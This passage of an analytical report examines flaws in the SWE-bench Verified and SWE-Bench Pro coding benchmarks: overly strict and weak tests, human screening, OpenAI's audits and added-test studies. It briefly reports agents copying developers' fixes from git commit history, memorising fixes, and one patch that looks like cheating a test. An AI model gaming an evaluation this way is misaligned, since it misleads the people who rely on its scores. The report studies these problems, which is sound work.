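Two of the researchers classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand and judged that 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes. Some clearly contain bugs. For example, Sphinx, a program for producing documentation, has to turn parsed Python code back into text, and one agent's patch makes it turn `A[()]` into `A[]`, which isn't valid Python.

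### When the added tests are too strict

GPT-5 can see the reference fix when it writes the tests, so it can easily turn one of the developers' arbitrary choices into a requirement. In pytest-7205, pytest crashed under a strict Python setting when it tried to display a test parameter made of raw bytes. The developers fixed this with an existing function that displays any value safely, and they limited its output to 42 characters. One of the added tests enforces that limit. The issue doesn't mention a length, and the function's usual limit is 240, so a patch that keeps the usual limit stops the crash but fails the test.

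*SWE-ABS* inspected the added tests for all 500 tasks, found this kind of problem in 53, and corrected those tests by hand before calculating the main results. With those 53 tasks left out, the tests rejected 1,683 patches (15.2% of the total) instead of 2,184, and the average drop was 11.22 points. Nearly a quarter of the rejections therefore depend on the hand corrections being right.

The paper reports overly strict tests in 53 of 500 tasks (10.6%). But the added tests reject no patches in about half of the 500 tasks. Of the 251 tasks where they reject at least one patch, 45 (18%) had needed corrections.

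The corrections probably missed some unfair tests. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) wanted reliable verdicts on 90 Django patches to test AI reviewers. Sixty of the patches passed the Verified tests but failed the SWE-ABS tests, and 30 passed both. AI agents checked each verdict against written rules, the three researchers checked 30 patches each, and Shen made the final decisions.

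Eight of the 60 rejected patches were correct. Seven failed because a test checked an implementation detail that the issue didn't specify, such as the name of a helper function or the text of a message. The eighth failed because the test was broken.

The tests also accepted some wrong patches. Of the 30 patches that passed both sets of tests, three mishandled an input that no test included. SWE-ABS accepts about four times as many patches as it rejects, so if one in ten of the accepted patches were wrong, the missed bugs would outnumber the unfair rejections. Three patches are too few to establish that rate, but they do show that the true figure could be higher than 19.78%.

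After these corrections, 55 of the 90 patches counted as wrong. For 32 of the 55, an AI judge concluded that the issue may not require the behavior the failing test checks. The numeric password in django-10973 is one example. Whether such a patch is wrong depends on whether the benchmark is meant to measure agreement with the developers' code or success at the task described in the issue.

### Why UTBoost found so much less

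On the same 11,041 patches, *UTBoost*'s tests lowered the average score by 0.7 points, compared with 14.56 for SWE-ABS. Almost all of the difference arises because SWE-ABS found weaknesses in many more tasks. UTBoost's tests rejected 105 patches in 10 tasks (about ten per task), and SWE-ABS's tests rejected 2,184 patches in 251 tasks (about nine per task).

UTBoost used GPT-4o, a much older model than GPT-5, and didn't show it the reference fix, so the model had to predict from the issue text what an agent might get wrong. SWE-ABS showed GPT-5 the correct code and the lines that the tests had missed. SWE-ABS's invented patches explain less of the gap, since its first tests had already lowered scores by 10.34 points.

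SWE-ABS also works with GLM-4.7, an open-weight model, in place of GPT-5. In a trial on 50 tasks, each model found weaknesses in 31. GLM-4.7's tests lowered scores by 15.93 points, compared with 19.40 for GPT-5's.

The agents had also improved. UTBoost found 26 weak tasks using patches from 2024, but its tests rejected patches from the later top 30 agents on only ten of those tasks. Newer agents presumably handle many of the cases its tests were designed to check.

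Part of the gap may also come from unfair rejections by SWE-ABS. Seeing the reference fix helps a model find real omissions, but it also gives the model more arbitrary details to copy. With the 53 disputed tasks excluded, the drop is still 11.22 points, 16 times UTBoost's, so excess strictness in those tasks can't explain most of the gap.

*SWE-ABS* found a similar problem in SWE-Bench Pro. The paper's added tests rejected at least one accepted patch in 97 of 150 sampled tasks, and the average score on the sample fell by 16.46 points. That drop doesn't apply directly to the best agent's score on Pro, which was then 45.89%, because the sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, so scores on it were higher to begin with. The paper describes checking the added tests by hand only for Verified, so some of the rejections on Pro may be unfair.

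### Tests designed for one patch at a time

*TestJack*, from October 2026, is meant to avoid the weakness of UTBoost's tests and the strictness of SWE-ABS's. A GPT-5.5 agent reads each accepted patch and looks for requirements in the prompt that the patch may not meet. It then writes a test for each suspected failure. A test counts only if the reference fix passes it and the patch fails it.

A second AI agent compares the test with the prompt and rejects the test if it checks anything the prompt doesn't require. This agent isn't allowed to infer requirements from the reference fix, which serves only to confirm that the test's expected result is correct.

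| Benchmark | Accepted patches | Rejected by TestJack | Resolve rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 10 (18.2%) | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| Total | 4,487 | 1,545 (34.4%) | 50.6% → 33.2% |

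The paper's headline figure of 34.4% mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied 80% of the rejected patches. The figures for Verified and Pro are easier to compare because both come from GPT-5.6-sol in the same simple agent program, with two attempts at each task. The model's accepted patches failed almost four times as often on Pro as on Verified. Pro's prompts include written requirements, which give a patch more stated requirements to miss, and its changes are larger.

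One rejected patch is for Navidrome, a music server. The prompt specifies a new database column to store the locations of an album's image files. GPT-5.6-sol added the matching field to the program's code but never created the column, so the program can't save the locations. The only graded test checks that Navidrome detects a file called `cover.jpg` when it scans a folder, and the patch does that correctly. Tests already in the repository fail with the message "no such column: image_files", but the benchmark doesn't run them. Running all the developers' tests had exposed the same gap in Verified.

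In another case, Open Library, an online book catalog, needed to count how many of a reader's notes it couldn't move because they clashed with existing notes. The official test contains one clash. GPT-5.6-sol's patch always reports one failure, however many notes clash, and also fails to move the notes that don't. This looks like cheating, but *TestJack* makes no claim about the model's intent. The prompt's example mentions "one failure", and its wording could mean that a single clash should cancel the whole move.

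TestJack's 7.6% for Verified is much lower than SWE-ABS's 19.78%. TestJack examined one recent model, while SWE-ABS examined 30 agents from 2025, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. TestJack's stricter rule about what a test may require probably also matters. In Shen and colleagues' check, at most 23 of the 60 patches that SWE-ABS had rejected clearly broke a requirement in the issue. If that proportion held for all of SWE-ABS's rejections, its 19.78% would fall to about 7.6%. The match with TestJack is a coincidence, since the 60 patches were all for Django and came from other agents, but the estimate suggests that the two studies may disagree more about what the agents had to do than about the code.

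TestJack and SWE-ABS disagree about individual patches, however. *TestJack* also ran the SWE-ABS method on the other three benchmarks in the table. SWE-ABS rejected 248 patches there and TestJack rejected 1,265, but only about 125 were rejected by both. TestJack found many failures that SWE-ABS missed, probably because its tests target what each patch does. It also failed to confirm about half of SWE-ABS's rejections. Some of those may be unfair rejections, and others may be bugs that TestJack missed. TestJack relies on language models to interpret the prompt, so its verdicts can be wrong too.

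### Would the maintainers merge it?

Projects don't accept code just because it passes tests. METR studied whether maintainers would accept patches written by models. It recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in Verified. They reviewed 296 patches from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

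The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68%, though the projects had merged all 47. Reviewers evidently differ in what they will accept, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model whose patches the maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' merge rates were 24.2 points below their benchmark scores on average, and roughly half of the accepted patches would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

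Fewer than half of the patches may have been wrong, because the maintainers could reject a patch for poor code as well as for failing to fix the issue or breaking other code. Code that is long-winded or ignores the project's standards can still fix the bug, and the benchmark wasn't meant to measure style. The share of patches that the maintainers would merge hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many more patches passed the tests and were rejected only for quality.

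Some of the rejections involved real failures that the tests had missed. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a much higher overall pass rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also produced more patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue.

The remaining 31 patches in the study had failed the benchmark's tests. They covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one of those issues (3.7%). This is some evidence that the tests uncommonly reject valid patches in these projects, but with only 27 issues, the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 20%.

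The comparison with human developers is also uneven, because the human patches had already gone through review and revision, while the models got a single attempt and no feedback. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The study includes no models released in 2026.

*SWE-Gate* (2026) has a separate set of tests for requirements that maintainers raised during code review, such as compatibility with existing code. Many patches that fix the reported problem fail these tests. The benchmark reports this result separately from whether the patch fixes the problem, so a patch that fails only the review tests doesn't have to count as a failed fix.

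## Did human screening make SWE-bench Verified sound?

Human screening removed many bad tasks from SWE-bench, but it left enough to matter once agents could solve most of the others. In 2024, OpenAI was using SWE-bench to track how well its models could program without help, and its staff noticed that agents sometimes failed because a task was badly set up. The company paid software developers to find the bad tasks and built SWE-bench Verified from the tasks that passed their review. Eighteen months later, it re-examined the hardest part of SWE-bench Verified and found serious flaws in more than half of those tasks.

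### The 2024 campaign

OpenAI recruited 93 developers with Python experience and had them annotate 1,699 tasks, a random sample of the original 2,294. Its engineers had first labeled 50 tasks with particular care, and the developers had to pass onboarding tests based on those tasks before joining. They didn't have to know the 12 projects beforehand, but they had time to study each codebase they worked on.

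OpenAI's instructions took an annotator through each task in the same order:

1. Open the PR and look through it and the relevant code.
2. Read the issue text and rate how clearly it specifies the task.
3. Study the reference fix and the PR's tests, and rate whether every reasonable solution would pass.
4. Estimate how long an experienced engineer would need for the fix.
5. Answer yes or no to whether the task has any other major problem.

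Both ratings ran from 0 to 3:

| Rating | Issue text | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes clear what a solution requires | All correct solutions pass | Kept |
| 1 | Leaves some blanks but has a sensible interpretation | Most correct solutions pass, but some unusual ones may fail | Kept |
| 2 | Too vague to show what success would look like | Some perfectly reasonable solutions may fail | Removed |
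| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow, too broad, or about something else | Removed |

Three annotators rated each task separately, and the most severe rating counted, so a single rating of 2 was enough to remove a task. The company expected this rule to remove some good tasks and accepted that to have more confidence in the rest.

At least one annotator objected to the issue text in 38.3% of the tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the sample, including tasks with other major problems. The first two figures add up to 99.4%, which is 31.1 points more than the share removed, so at least 31.1% of the tasks drew both objections. At least four in five of the tasks flagged for vague issue text were therefore also flagged for unfair tests, as one would expect if the two ratings often reflect the same problem.

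About 540 tasks remained after the screening. To make a set of 500, OpenAI included as many tasks as it could that needed more than an hour of work, then chose the rest at random.

### Why GPT-4o's score doubled

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified, both times with Agentless, an open-source program for running a model on such tasks. The screening removed both unfair tasks and hard ones, and either change should raise scores. Annotators estimated that about 22% of the sampled tasks would take more than an hour, but such tasks make up only 9% of Verified. Roughly one in eight of the long tasks was kept, compared with more than a third of the shorter ones.

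To test whether scores rose on Verified only because it had more easy tasks, OpenAI compared scores within each band of difficulty. If that were the only reason, an agent would do no better within a band, such as the 15-minute tasks, than it had before. This was the pattern on SWE-bench Lite, whose builders had picked easier tasks on purpose. On Verified, average scores rose within the bands too, most clearly in the two easiest, which contain most of the tasks.

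This is good evidence that the mix of difficulty bands doesn't explain the whole rise. It is weaker evidence that fairness explains the rest, because the removed tasks could also have been the harder ones within each band. The time estimates are rough. In a small METR test cited by Brand and Denain, engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to fix four tasks from the "under 15 minutes" band. OpenAI also ran each agent program only once.

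GPT-4o's scores suggest that many of the removed tasks were solvable. If the 1,699 screened tasks were typical of the benchmark and the 500 were typical of those the filter kept, GPT-4o must have passed about 8% of the removed tasks to reach 16% overall. Some of those passes may have been wrong patches that passed weak tests, but the figure is consistent with OpenAI's description of its filter as probably "overzealous".

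### What nobody rated

Annotators were asked whether the tests would reject correct solutions, but not whether they would accept incorrect ones. The annotation instructions put the question about tests under the heading "False Negatives", and annotators could report a weak test only in the free-form field for other major problems. OpenAI's announcement gives easily gamed tests as an example of what belonged in that field, but the instructions don't mention them, so annotators had to think of the problem themselves.

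The wording of the scale makes this omission easy to miss. The best rating, for tests that "perfectly cover all possible solutions", means only that every correct solution passes, though it sounds like a rating of thoroughness. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a paper on rating tasks with language models, reuses OpenAI's ratings under the name "test coverage" and warns that poor coverage may let incorrect solutions pass, but the ratings measure nearly the opposite problem, whether tests reject correct solutions. The description of Verified on SWE-bench's website also overstates the screening when it credits the annotators with ensuring that "the test patches are correct".

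This helps explain why later studies found so many wrong patches among those that Verified accepts. By the time OpenAI reviewed SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, it had made low-coverage tests a separate category.

The scale also let some overly strict tests through by design. Annotators gave a 1 to tests that would fail only "unusual" correct solutions, and those tests stayed in. An annotator who thinks of two or three ways to fix a bug may call a fourth unusual, but when dozens of agents attempt the same bug, at least one is likely to submit that fix.

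### The February 2026 audit

The slowdown in scores on Verified led OpenAI to re-examine the tasks. It selected the 138 that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, twice as many as in 2024, and another team checked every problem they reported.

They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a podcast interview with Mia Glaese and Olivia Watkins of OpenAI, gives counts for the two main categories, from which the others follow:

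| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests of unrequested behavior | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other material flaws | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| No material flaw found | 56 | 40.6% | 11.2% |
| Not audited | 362 | – | 72.4% |

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same, citing these flaws and the models' memorization of the original fixes.

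### What the 59.4% means

The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. They made up 59.4% of the audited group, which OpenAI chose because a strong model struggled with it. Flawed tasks are more common in such a group, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark.

The larger figure can't apply to all 500 tasks. If it did, only about 203 would be sound, yet the best model had already passed about 404. That model would have had to pass about 200 tasks with flaws that OpenAI considers serious enough to make a task extremely difficult or impossible.

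The introduction to the Latent Space interview describes more than 60% of "remaining problems" as "unsolvable", which is also too strong. OpenAI selected tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, so o3 may have passed some of them in some runs.

The 16.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark either, because nobody audited the other 362 tasks. o3 consistently solved those tasks, so their tests must accept at least one kind of solution a model can produce, but they may still reject others. Overly strict tests are probably much rarer among them. The automated judges that Aggarwal and Hu ran on all 500 tasks flagged 85% of the tasks that no top submission had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of top submissions had solved.

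The audit provides even less evidence about weak tests. Its main categories both concern correct patches that fail, and it covered only tasks that o3 had trouble passing. Because o3 would consistently pass a test that accepts almost anything, the selection would tend to leave out tasks with such tests. We therefore can't use the 82 tasks to estimate how many accepted patches are wrong.

Outsiders can't easily check the audit. In 2024, OpenAI released all its annotations and the rubric. In 2026, it published the finding but not the labels for individual tasks, as Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Researchers therefore can't exclude the 82 tasks and recalculate a model's score, or see where they would disagree with the reviewers.

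OpenAI still calls Verified "a big improvement" on the original, which seems fair. GPT-4o scored 33.2% in 2024, so the 82 flawed tasks could account for at most a quarter of its failures.

### Epoch AI's lower estimate

In June 2025, Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions on the leaderboard had solved. They inspected 40 of these by hand and judged 14 (35%) invalid, because the issue was unclear or the tests were too restrictive.

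If 35% of all the unsolved tasks were invalid, the invalid ones would make up about 6% of the benchmark. Assuming the same rate among tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved raised the total to 10%. The estimate does not count any errors among tasks that three or more submissions had solved.

Brand and Denain judged tasks strictly because they wanted an upper bound on the number of flawed ones. They even rejected a task because its issue mentions a failure with negative hours while the tests also check negative minutes. A good developer might well have covered that related case. The 82 tasks OpenAI found flawed still exceed this bound, even without counting any errors in the 362 tasks it didn't audit.

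The two estimates are based on similar numbers of difficult tasks. If Epoch's upper figure of 50 flawed tasks is 35% of the group, the group contains about 143 tasks, close to OpenAI's 138. The estimates therefore differ mainly because OpenAI's reviewers found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks they examined, while Brand and Denain found flaws in 35%.

Chance could account for part of that difference, since a sample of 40 gives a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 51%. The groups of tasks also differed. But OpenAI had at least six engineers review every task, and more reviewers usually find more flaws.

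Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, where the group reports its own test runs, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still cites the 5% to 10% estimate. Epoch runs only 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't work reliably on its systems. Some of their tests need network access, for example, and others need conflicting software versions. AI companies have also left out such tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489.

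The 2024 annotators could hardly have caught these faults, because they were told to read the tests, not run them. The effect on scores is probably small. Elsewhere, at least one agent has solved 11 of the 16 tasks that Epoch excluded, and leaving out all 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's public score by only 0.1 points.

### Why three annotators missed so much

The annotators often disagreed. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur et al., 2025) measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. OpenAI's published annotations scored 0.41 for the tests and 0.24 for the issue text, well below the usual minimum of about 0.67.

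Oliva and colleagues then tried the procedure themselves. Seven researchers spent a week studying OpenAI's annotations and settling differences in daily meetings, then rated 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, with two researchers rating each task. In seven weeks, their agreement never reached the minimum on either scale, and their agreement about the tests once fell slightly below zero. They agreed most about the tests in a week with many tasks from a project they had already discussed in depth, and least when they moved to one they didn't know well. They concluded that such ratings need people who actively contribute to the project.

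Because the annotators disagreed so often, OpenAI was right to let the most severe rating decide. Going by the counts in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, at least one annotator objected to the tests in roughly 1,038 tasks, but all three objected in only 321 of them. A majority vote would have kept some of the remaining tasks.

Random oversights alone should not have let many bad tasks past three people, though. If annotators worked independently, every unfair test were equally easy to spot, and no objection were mistaken, each annotator would have to catch about two thirds of the unfair tests to produce 321 unanimous objections out of 1,038. All three would then miss the same unfair test about (1/3)³ of the time, or 4%, which is around 40 tasks in the whole sample.

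*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* suggests a much larger number. Two of its researchers reviewed the roughly 660 tasks whose tests all three annotators had accepted, and removed 148 because the tests require an exact error message that the issue doesn't give. The annotators apparently shared a tolerance for such tests, so using three of them was little better than using one. They weren't consistent, however. In django-15869, which asks the developers to retire a template filter, all three objected to a test that requires the exact text of the warning.

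Some of the 148 removals look mistaken. In the paper's example, Django printed a stack trace instead of a readable message when someone misused certain subcommands. The test expects a line that ends "invalid int value: 'twelve'". Python's standard library produces that wording, so an agent that restored normal error handling would match it without guessing. The annotators were probably right to accept this test.

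Annotators also saw the developers' solution before they judged whether the issue text was clear enough to work from, because the instructions had them read the PR first. Someone who has just read a function called `get_annotation` may easily forget that a person with only the issue text would not know the name. The instructions listed new function names and error messages among the most common problems, yet all three annotators rated the tests for pylint-4551 at 0 or 1.

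In other cases, annotators saw images that an agent might not, and OpenAI told them to assume that images in the issue would be visible. An issue in matplotlib-25859 asks what two parameters mean in code shown in a screenshot, which a text-only model can't see.

The annotators also had limited time. Oliva and colleagues estimate that the screening took about 2,265 hours, or about 27 minutes per review. Glaese told Latent Space that three reviews per task were necessary and that "maybe we should have done more".

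The reviewers in 2026 had another advantage besides their number. Annotators in 2024 had to imagine the correct fixes that a test might reject, but Watkins believes the later reviewers could look at what models had submitted. He said a flaw is much easier to find when looking at a strong agent's best attempt. For example, the flaw in pylint-4551 is obvious when a patch draws the right diagram and then fails on an import error. Such good attempts were scarcer in 2024, when GPT-4o failed two thirds of the benchmark.

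## Did SWE-Bench Pro solve the problem?

SWE-Bench Pro tells agents many of the names and messages that the tests require, which removed one cause of correct solutions being rejected. The added text introduced new defects, and many of the old ones remained. When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended Pro instead. Less than five months later, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of Pro's public tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

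### Telling the agent what the tests expect

SWE-bench Verified dealt with vague issues by throwing them out. Pro's builders, at the data company Scale AI, tried to repair them. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe a prompt with up to three parts:

- The *problem statement* reads like a GitHub issue, but a person wrote it from the commit message, the PR and any discussion. For one task, the developers had left only the line "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". The rewritten version explains how the import fails, gives steps to reproduce the problem and lists the fields the program should read.
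- The *requirements* list behavior that the tests check. If a test looks for an exact error message, the list is supposed to quote it.
- The *interface* gives the name, file, inputs and outputs of each public function or class that the fix adds or changes. Tasks that need no such changes don't have this part.

These additions would have helped with the worst cases in Verified, such as pylint's `get_annotation` and scikit-learn's warning.

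People also checked the tests. Engineers built a working setup for each project, and an automatic check ran the tests several times with the reference fix to exclude any that failed at random. Reviewers then removed evaluation tests that were too broad or unrelated to the task description, and dropped any task left with none. But the paper doesn't describe checking whether the remaining tests would catch an incomplete fix. OpenAI's 2024 screening of Verified had the same gap.

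Deng and colleagues measured the effect of the additions by running two models with the problem statement alone. GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to false rejections, since agents without the extra text choose designs that the tests weren't written to accept.

That is probably part of the explanation, but the requirements also specify what to build and where, so the work gets harder without them. The models were also limited to $2 and 50 turns per attempt, and an agent with less information has more to work out within those limits. Even with the full prompt, 394 of GPT-5's 541 failures ended without a submitted patch, so the tests did not cause those failures. The experiment shows that the additions matter a great deal, but not how many correct patches they keep the tests from rejecting.

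### The cost of a detailed prompt

The paper's main example comes from Open Library, which needed to look up books in Google Books when Amazon had no record of them. Under the requirements, the agent must write a function called `stage_from_google_books`, put it in a particular file and save the results with a particular method. The interface section adds more functions and two classes for running lookups in the background. Deng and colleagues say that requirements never include specific code. These include none, but they reveal much of the developers' design.

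This prompt is 6,008 characters long and contains about 39 names from the code, according to Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, the website of a competing benchmark. The median Pro prompt has about 3,000 characters, compared with about 2,100 in DeepSWE. The median issue in the original SWE-bench had only 140 words.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that with this much detail, Pro measures how well a model carries out a described change rather than how well it resolves ambiguity. That is a reasonable thing to measure. But Pro removes most of the ambiguity from the issues it keeps, which is hard to square with its leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. That page criticizes other benchmarks for removing ambiguous issues and so failing to reflect a developer's real work.

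The added text can also be wrong or incomplete. In the Open Library task about tables of contents, the prompt specifies one space where the tests require two. In another task, the tests call a function, `parseRpmQfLine`, that isn't in the prompt. An agent wrote the same logic inline, so the tests wouldn't compile and its patch failed.

Other prompts include requirements that the tests don't check. Jonathan Gabor, who published an audit of a sample of Pro tasks on the forum LessWrong, calls this "requirements inflation". In a task from Tutanota, an encrypted email service, the tests cover the main feature but not several implementation details in the requirements, so an agent can ignore those details and still pass.

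A patch can ignore any untested requirement and still pass. A test that was adequate for a two-line issue becomes weak when someone adds ten requirements to the issue without updating the test.

### OpenAI's July 2026 audit

OpenAI first ran an automated filter over each task's prompt, tests and model attempts. The filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI then reviewed those in two ways.

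In one review, AI agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, investigated each task. They had access to the task's repository and could run the tests and study how models had failed. After the agents had made several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision.

In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task. They formed an opinion from the prompt, the tests and the reference fix before looking at the filter's analysis or a model's attempt. They recorded what was wrong and how severe it was, and escalated disagreements.

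| | Agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the 286 flagged tasks | 70% | 87% |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share of all tasks with weak tests as a main problem | 4.1% (about 30 tasks) | 9.4% (about 69 tasks) |

The estimate of about 30% lies between the two totals. OpenAI sorted the defects into overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, weak tests and misleading prompts. *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*, a post by Faros AI, which sells a tool for scoring AI-written code, reports that overly strict tests were the most common.

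The engineers often chose several categories of defect for one task, and their judgments overlapped with the agents' for 74% of the categories the agents had assigned. This figure measures agreement about what kind of defect a task had, not whether it was broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports it as agreement in 74% of cases, which makes it sound as if the two reviews disagreed about whether a quarter of the tasks were broken.

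The engineers and agents disagreed most about weak tests, which the engineers flagged more than twice as often. OpenAI concludes that the agents were conservative and undercounted tasks with several problems. That seems likely, because a reviewer has to think of something a test leaves out to notice that it is weak, while an overly strict test often produces an error message.

The other 445 tasks did not get this deeper review. If one in ten of them were broken, the total would rise by about six percentage points. The reviews might also have been too harsh on the flagged tasks. "Not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any of the 286, although only 249 counted toward the total, presumably because the defects in the other 37 were less serious. Engineers who know that every task has been flagged may expect to find a fault. Including some unflagged tasks would have shown how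 often the engineers called an ordinary task broken and how many broken tasks the filter had missed.

### Too strict or too lenient?

Gabor had warned against Pro the day after OpenAI recommended it. He took 100 random tasks and had Claude look for requirements that appeared in the prompt but not in the tests, or the reverse. The most common problem was lenient tests, some of which barely checked the requested feature. In the NodeBB task, for instance, the tests for registering without an email address still supply one. He also found tests that were too strict or wrong, including the Flipt test that requires a bug.

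OpenAI's method of choosing tasks may explain part of this difference. Its filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which, as in the Verified audit, tends to leave out tasks with weak tests. A random sample doesn't have this bias. The 445 tasks that the filter didn't select may include many with weak tests.

For its post, Faros AI used an AI judge to score patches for about 100 Pro tasks, then examined 152 patches that had failed the tests but scored above the average passing patch. It classified 23% of them as valid solutions with a different design from the reference fix, and another 47% as near misses that had the right idea but failed on something incidental. Because it examined only patches that had failed, it could not have found any incorrect patches that the tests had accepted.

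But selection can't be the whole explanation. The agents and the engineers in OpenAI's audit reviewed the same 286 tasks and still disagreed about weak tests. Another random sample also suggests the opposite of Gabor's. Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, drew 30 tasks at random from Pro and had ten model setups attempt each one three times. An AI judge decided whether each patch solved the problem. Pro's tests had rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*.

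Datacurve has an obvious interest in finding fault with a rival, and with only 30 tasks, a few bad tests could shift both rates considerably. Still, its result doesn't necessarily conflict with Gabor's, because he counted tests and Datacurve counted verdicts. A test that skips half the requirements still gives the right verdict when an agent has met them all. A benchmark can therefore have many weak tests yet accept few wrong patches, at least from thorough agents.

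The audits also seem to have used different standards for a wrong patch. *TestJack* rejected 29.2% of GPT-5.6-sol's passes on Pro. Datacurve's error rates, applied to the model's score of 51.4%, would imply that only about 6% of its passes were wrong. Both studies used language models to judge the patches, and both standards are reasonable. *TestJack* counts a patch as wrong if it misses any requirement in the prompt, even a detail that a user might never notice. A judge that checks whether the patch solves the problem will probably accept many patches that miss such details.

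The dispute depends partly on the purpose of the long list of requirements. If the list describes what the user wants, then a patch that skips an item is incomplete, and Pro's tests are often too weak to catch it. If the list is mainly there to help agents pass overly strict tests, the untested items hardly matter, and the remaining strict tests are the larger problem. Deng and colleagues describe the requirements both as detail needed to solve the task and as protection against rejecting correct patches.

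### How a model can score 80.3%

According to OpenAI, the best score on Pro's public tasks reached 80.3%, which is hard to reconcile with its estimate that about 30% of them are broken. A model with that score passed 587 of the 731 tasks and failed 144. Even if every failure was on a broken task, the model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that OpenAI's agents judged broken, or 105 of the 249 that its engineers did. It probably passed more, because it surely failed some sound tasks too. If it solved 90% of the sound tasks, it passed more than half of the broken ones on either count.

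A broken task gives unreliable results, but it can still be possible to pass. Weak tests, for example, make a task easier to pass than it should be, but they explain only some of the passes. By the agents' count, weak tests were a main problem in only about 30 tasks, which leaves at least 26 of the 56 passes unexplained. By the engineers' count, they were a main problem in about 69 tasks, which leaves at least 36 of the 105 passes unexplained.

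In those cases, the model passed tests that OpenAI considered unfair, and it may have done so by guessing what the tests required. Pro's prompts already include most of the names, so an agent may have only one or two details left to guess, and a choice that looks arbitrary to a reviewer may be one that models make most of the time.

The model may also have remembered the fix. Deng and colleagues chose public projects with copyleft licenses, hoping that AI companies would leave such code out of their training data. These licenses require anyone who distributes modified code to share it under the same terms, but they do not stop anyone from downloading it. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's April 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5 marks the Pro score with a note about "evidence of memorization", and that Anthropic's screens flagged some Pro problems for Claude Opus 4.7.

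Memorization seems less severe on Pro than on Verified. CodingFleet's *SWE-bench Pro Explained* reports that in February 2026 OpenAI found it to be rarer, and that no model could reproduce a complete reference fix. But remembering a single function name can be enough to pass an overly strict test.

Some agents looked up the answer in the task's Git repository, which stores the project's past changes. If the repository also contains changes made after the task's starting point, an agent can search them for the developers' fix. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the commit history.

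The company behind the code editor Cursor tried to measure the effect. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) reports that one model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, and that its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor closed off access. The model could evidently solve many of those tasks without retrieving the fix. Even 73.0% is slightly more than the share of tasks that OpenAI left unchallenged, so retrieval doesn't fully explain the passes on broken tasks either.

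High scores also cast doubt on Datacurve's figure for false rejections. If Pro's tests rejected 24% of all correct patches, an agent that solved every task correctly would score 76%. The rate must be lower for a model that scores 80.3%. Datacurve's 30 tasks may have been unusually bad, or its judge may have counted some wrong patches as correct. The highest-scoring model may also meet the tests' unstated requirements more often than the ten setups that Datacurve tried.

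The starting point of the climb to 80.3% is also misleading. OpenAI's starting figure of 23.3% matches GPT-5's original score at medium effort, when the benchmark's builders limited each attempt to $2 and 50 turns. GPT-5 at high effort scored 25.9% under those limits and 41.8% without the cost cap. Removing the cap raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 17.6% to 42.7%. A larger budget for models of that generation could therefore account for about a third of the 57-point rise.

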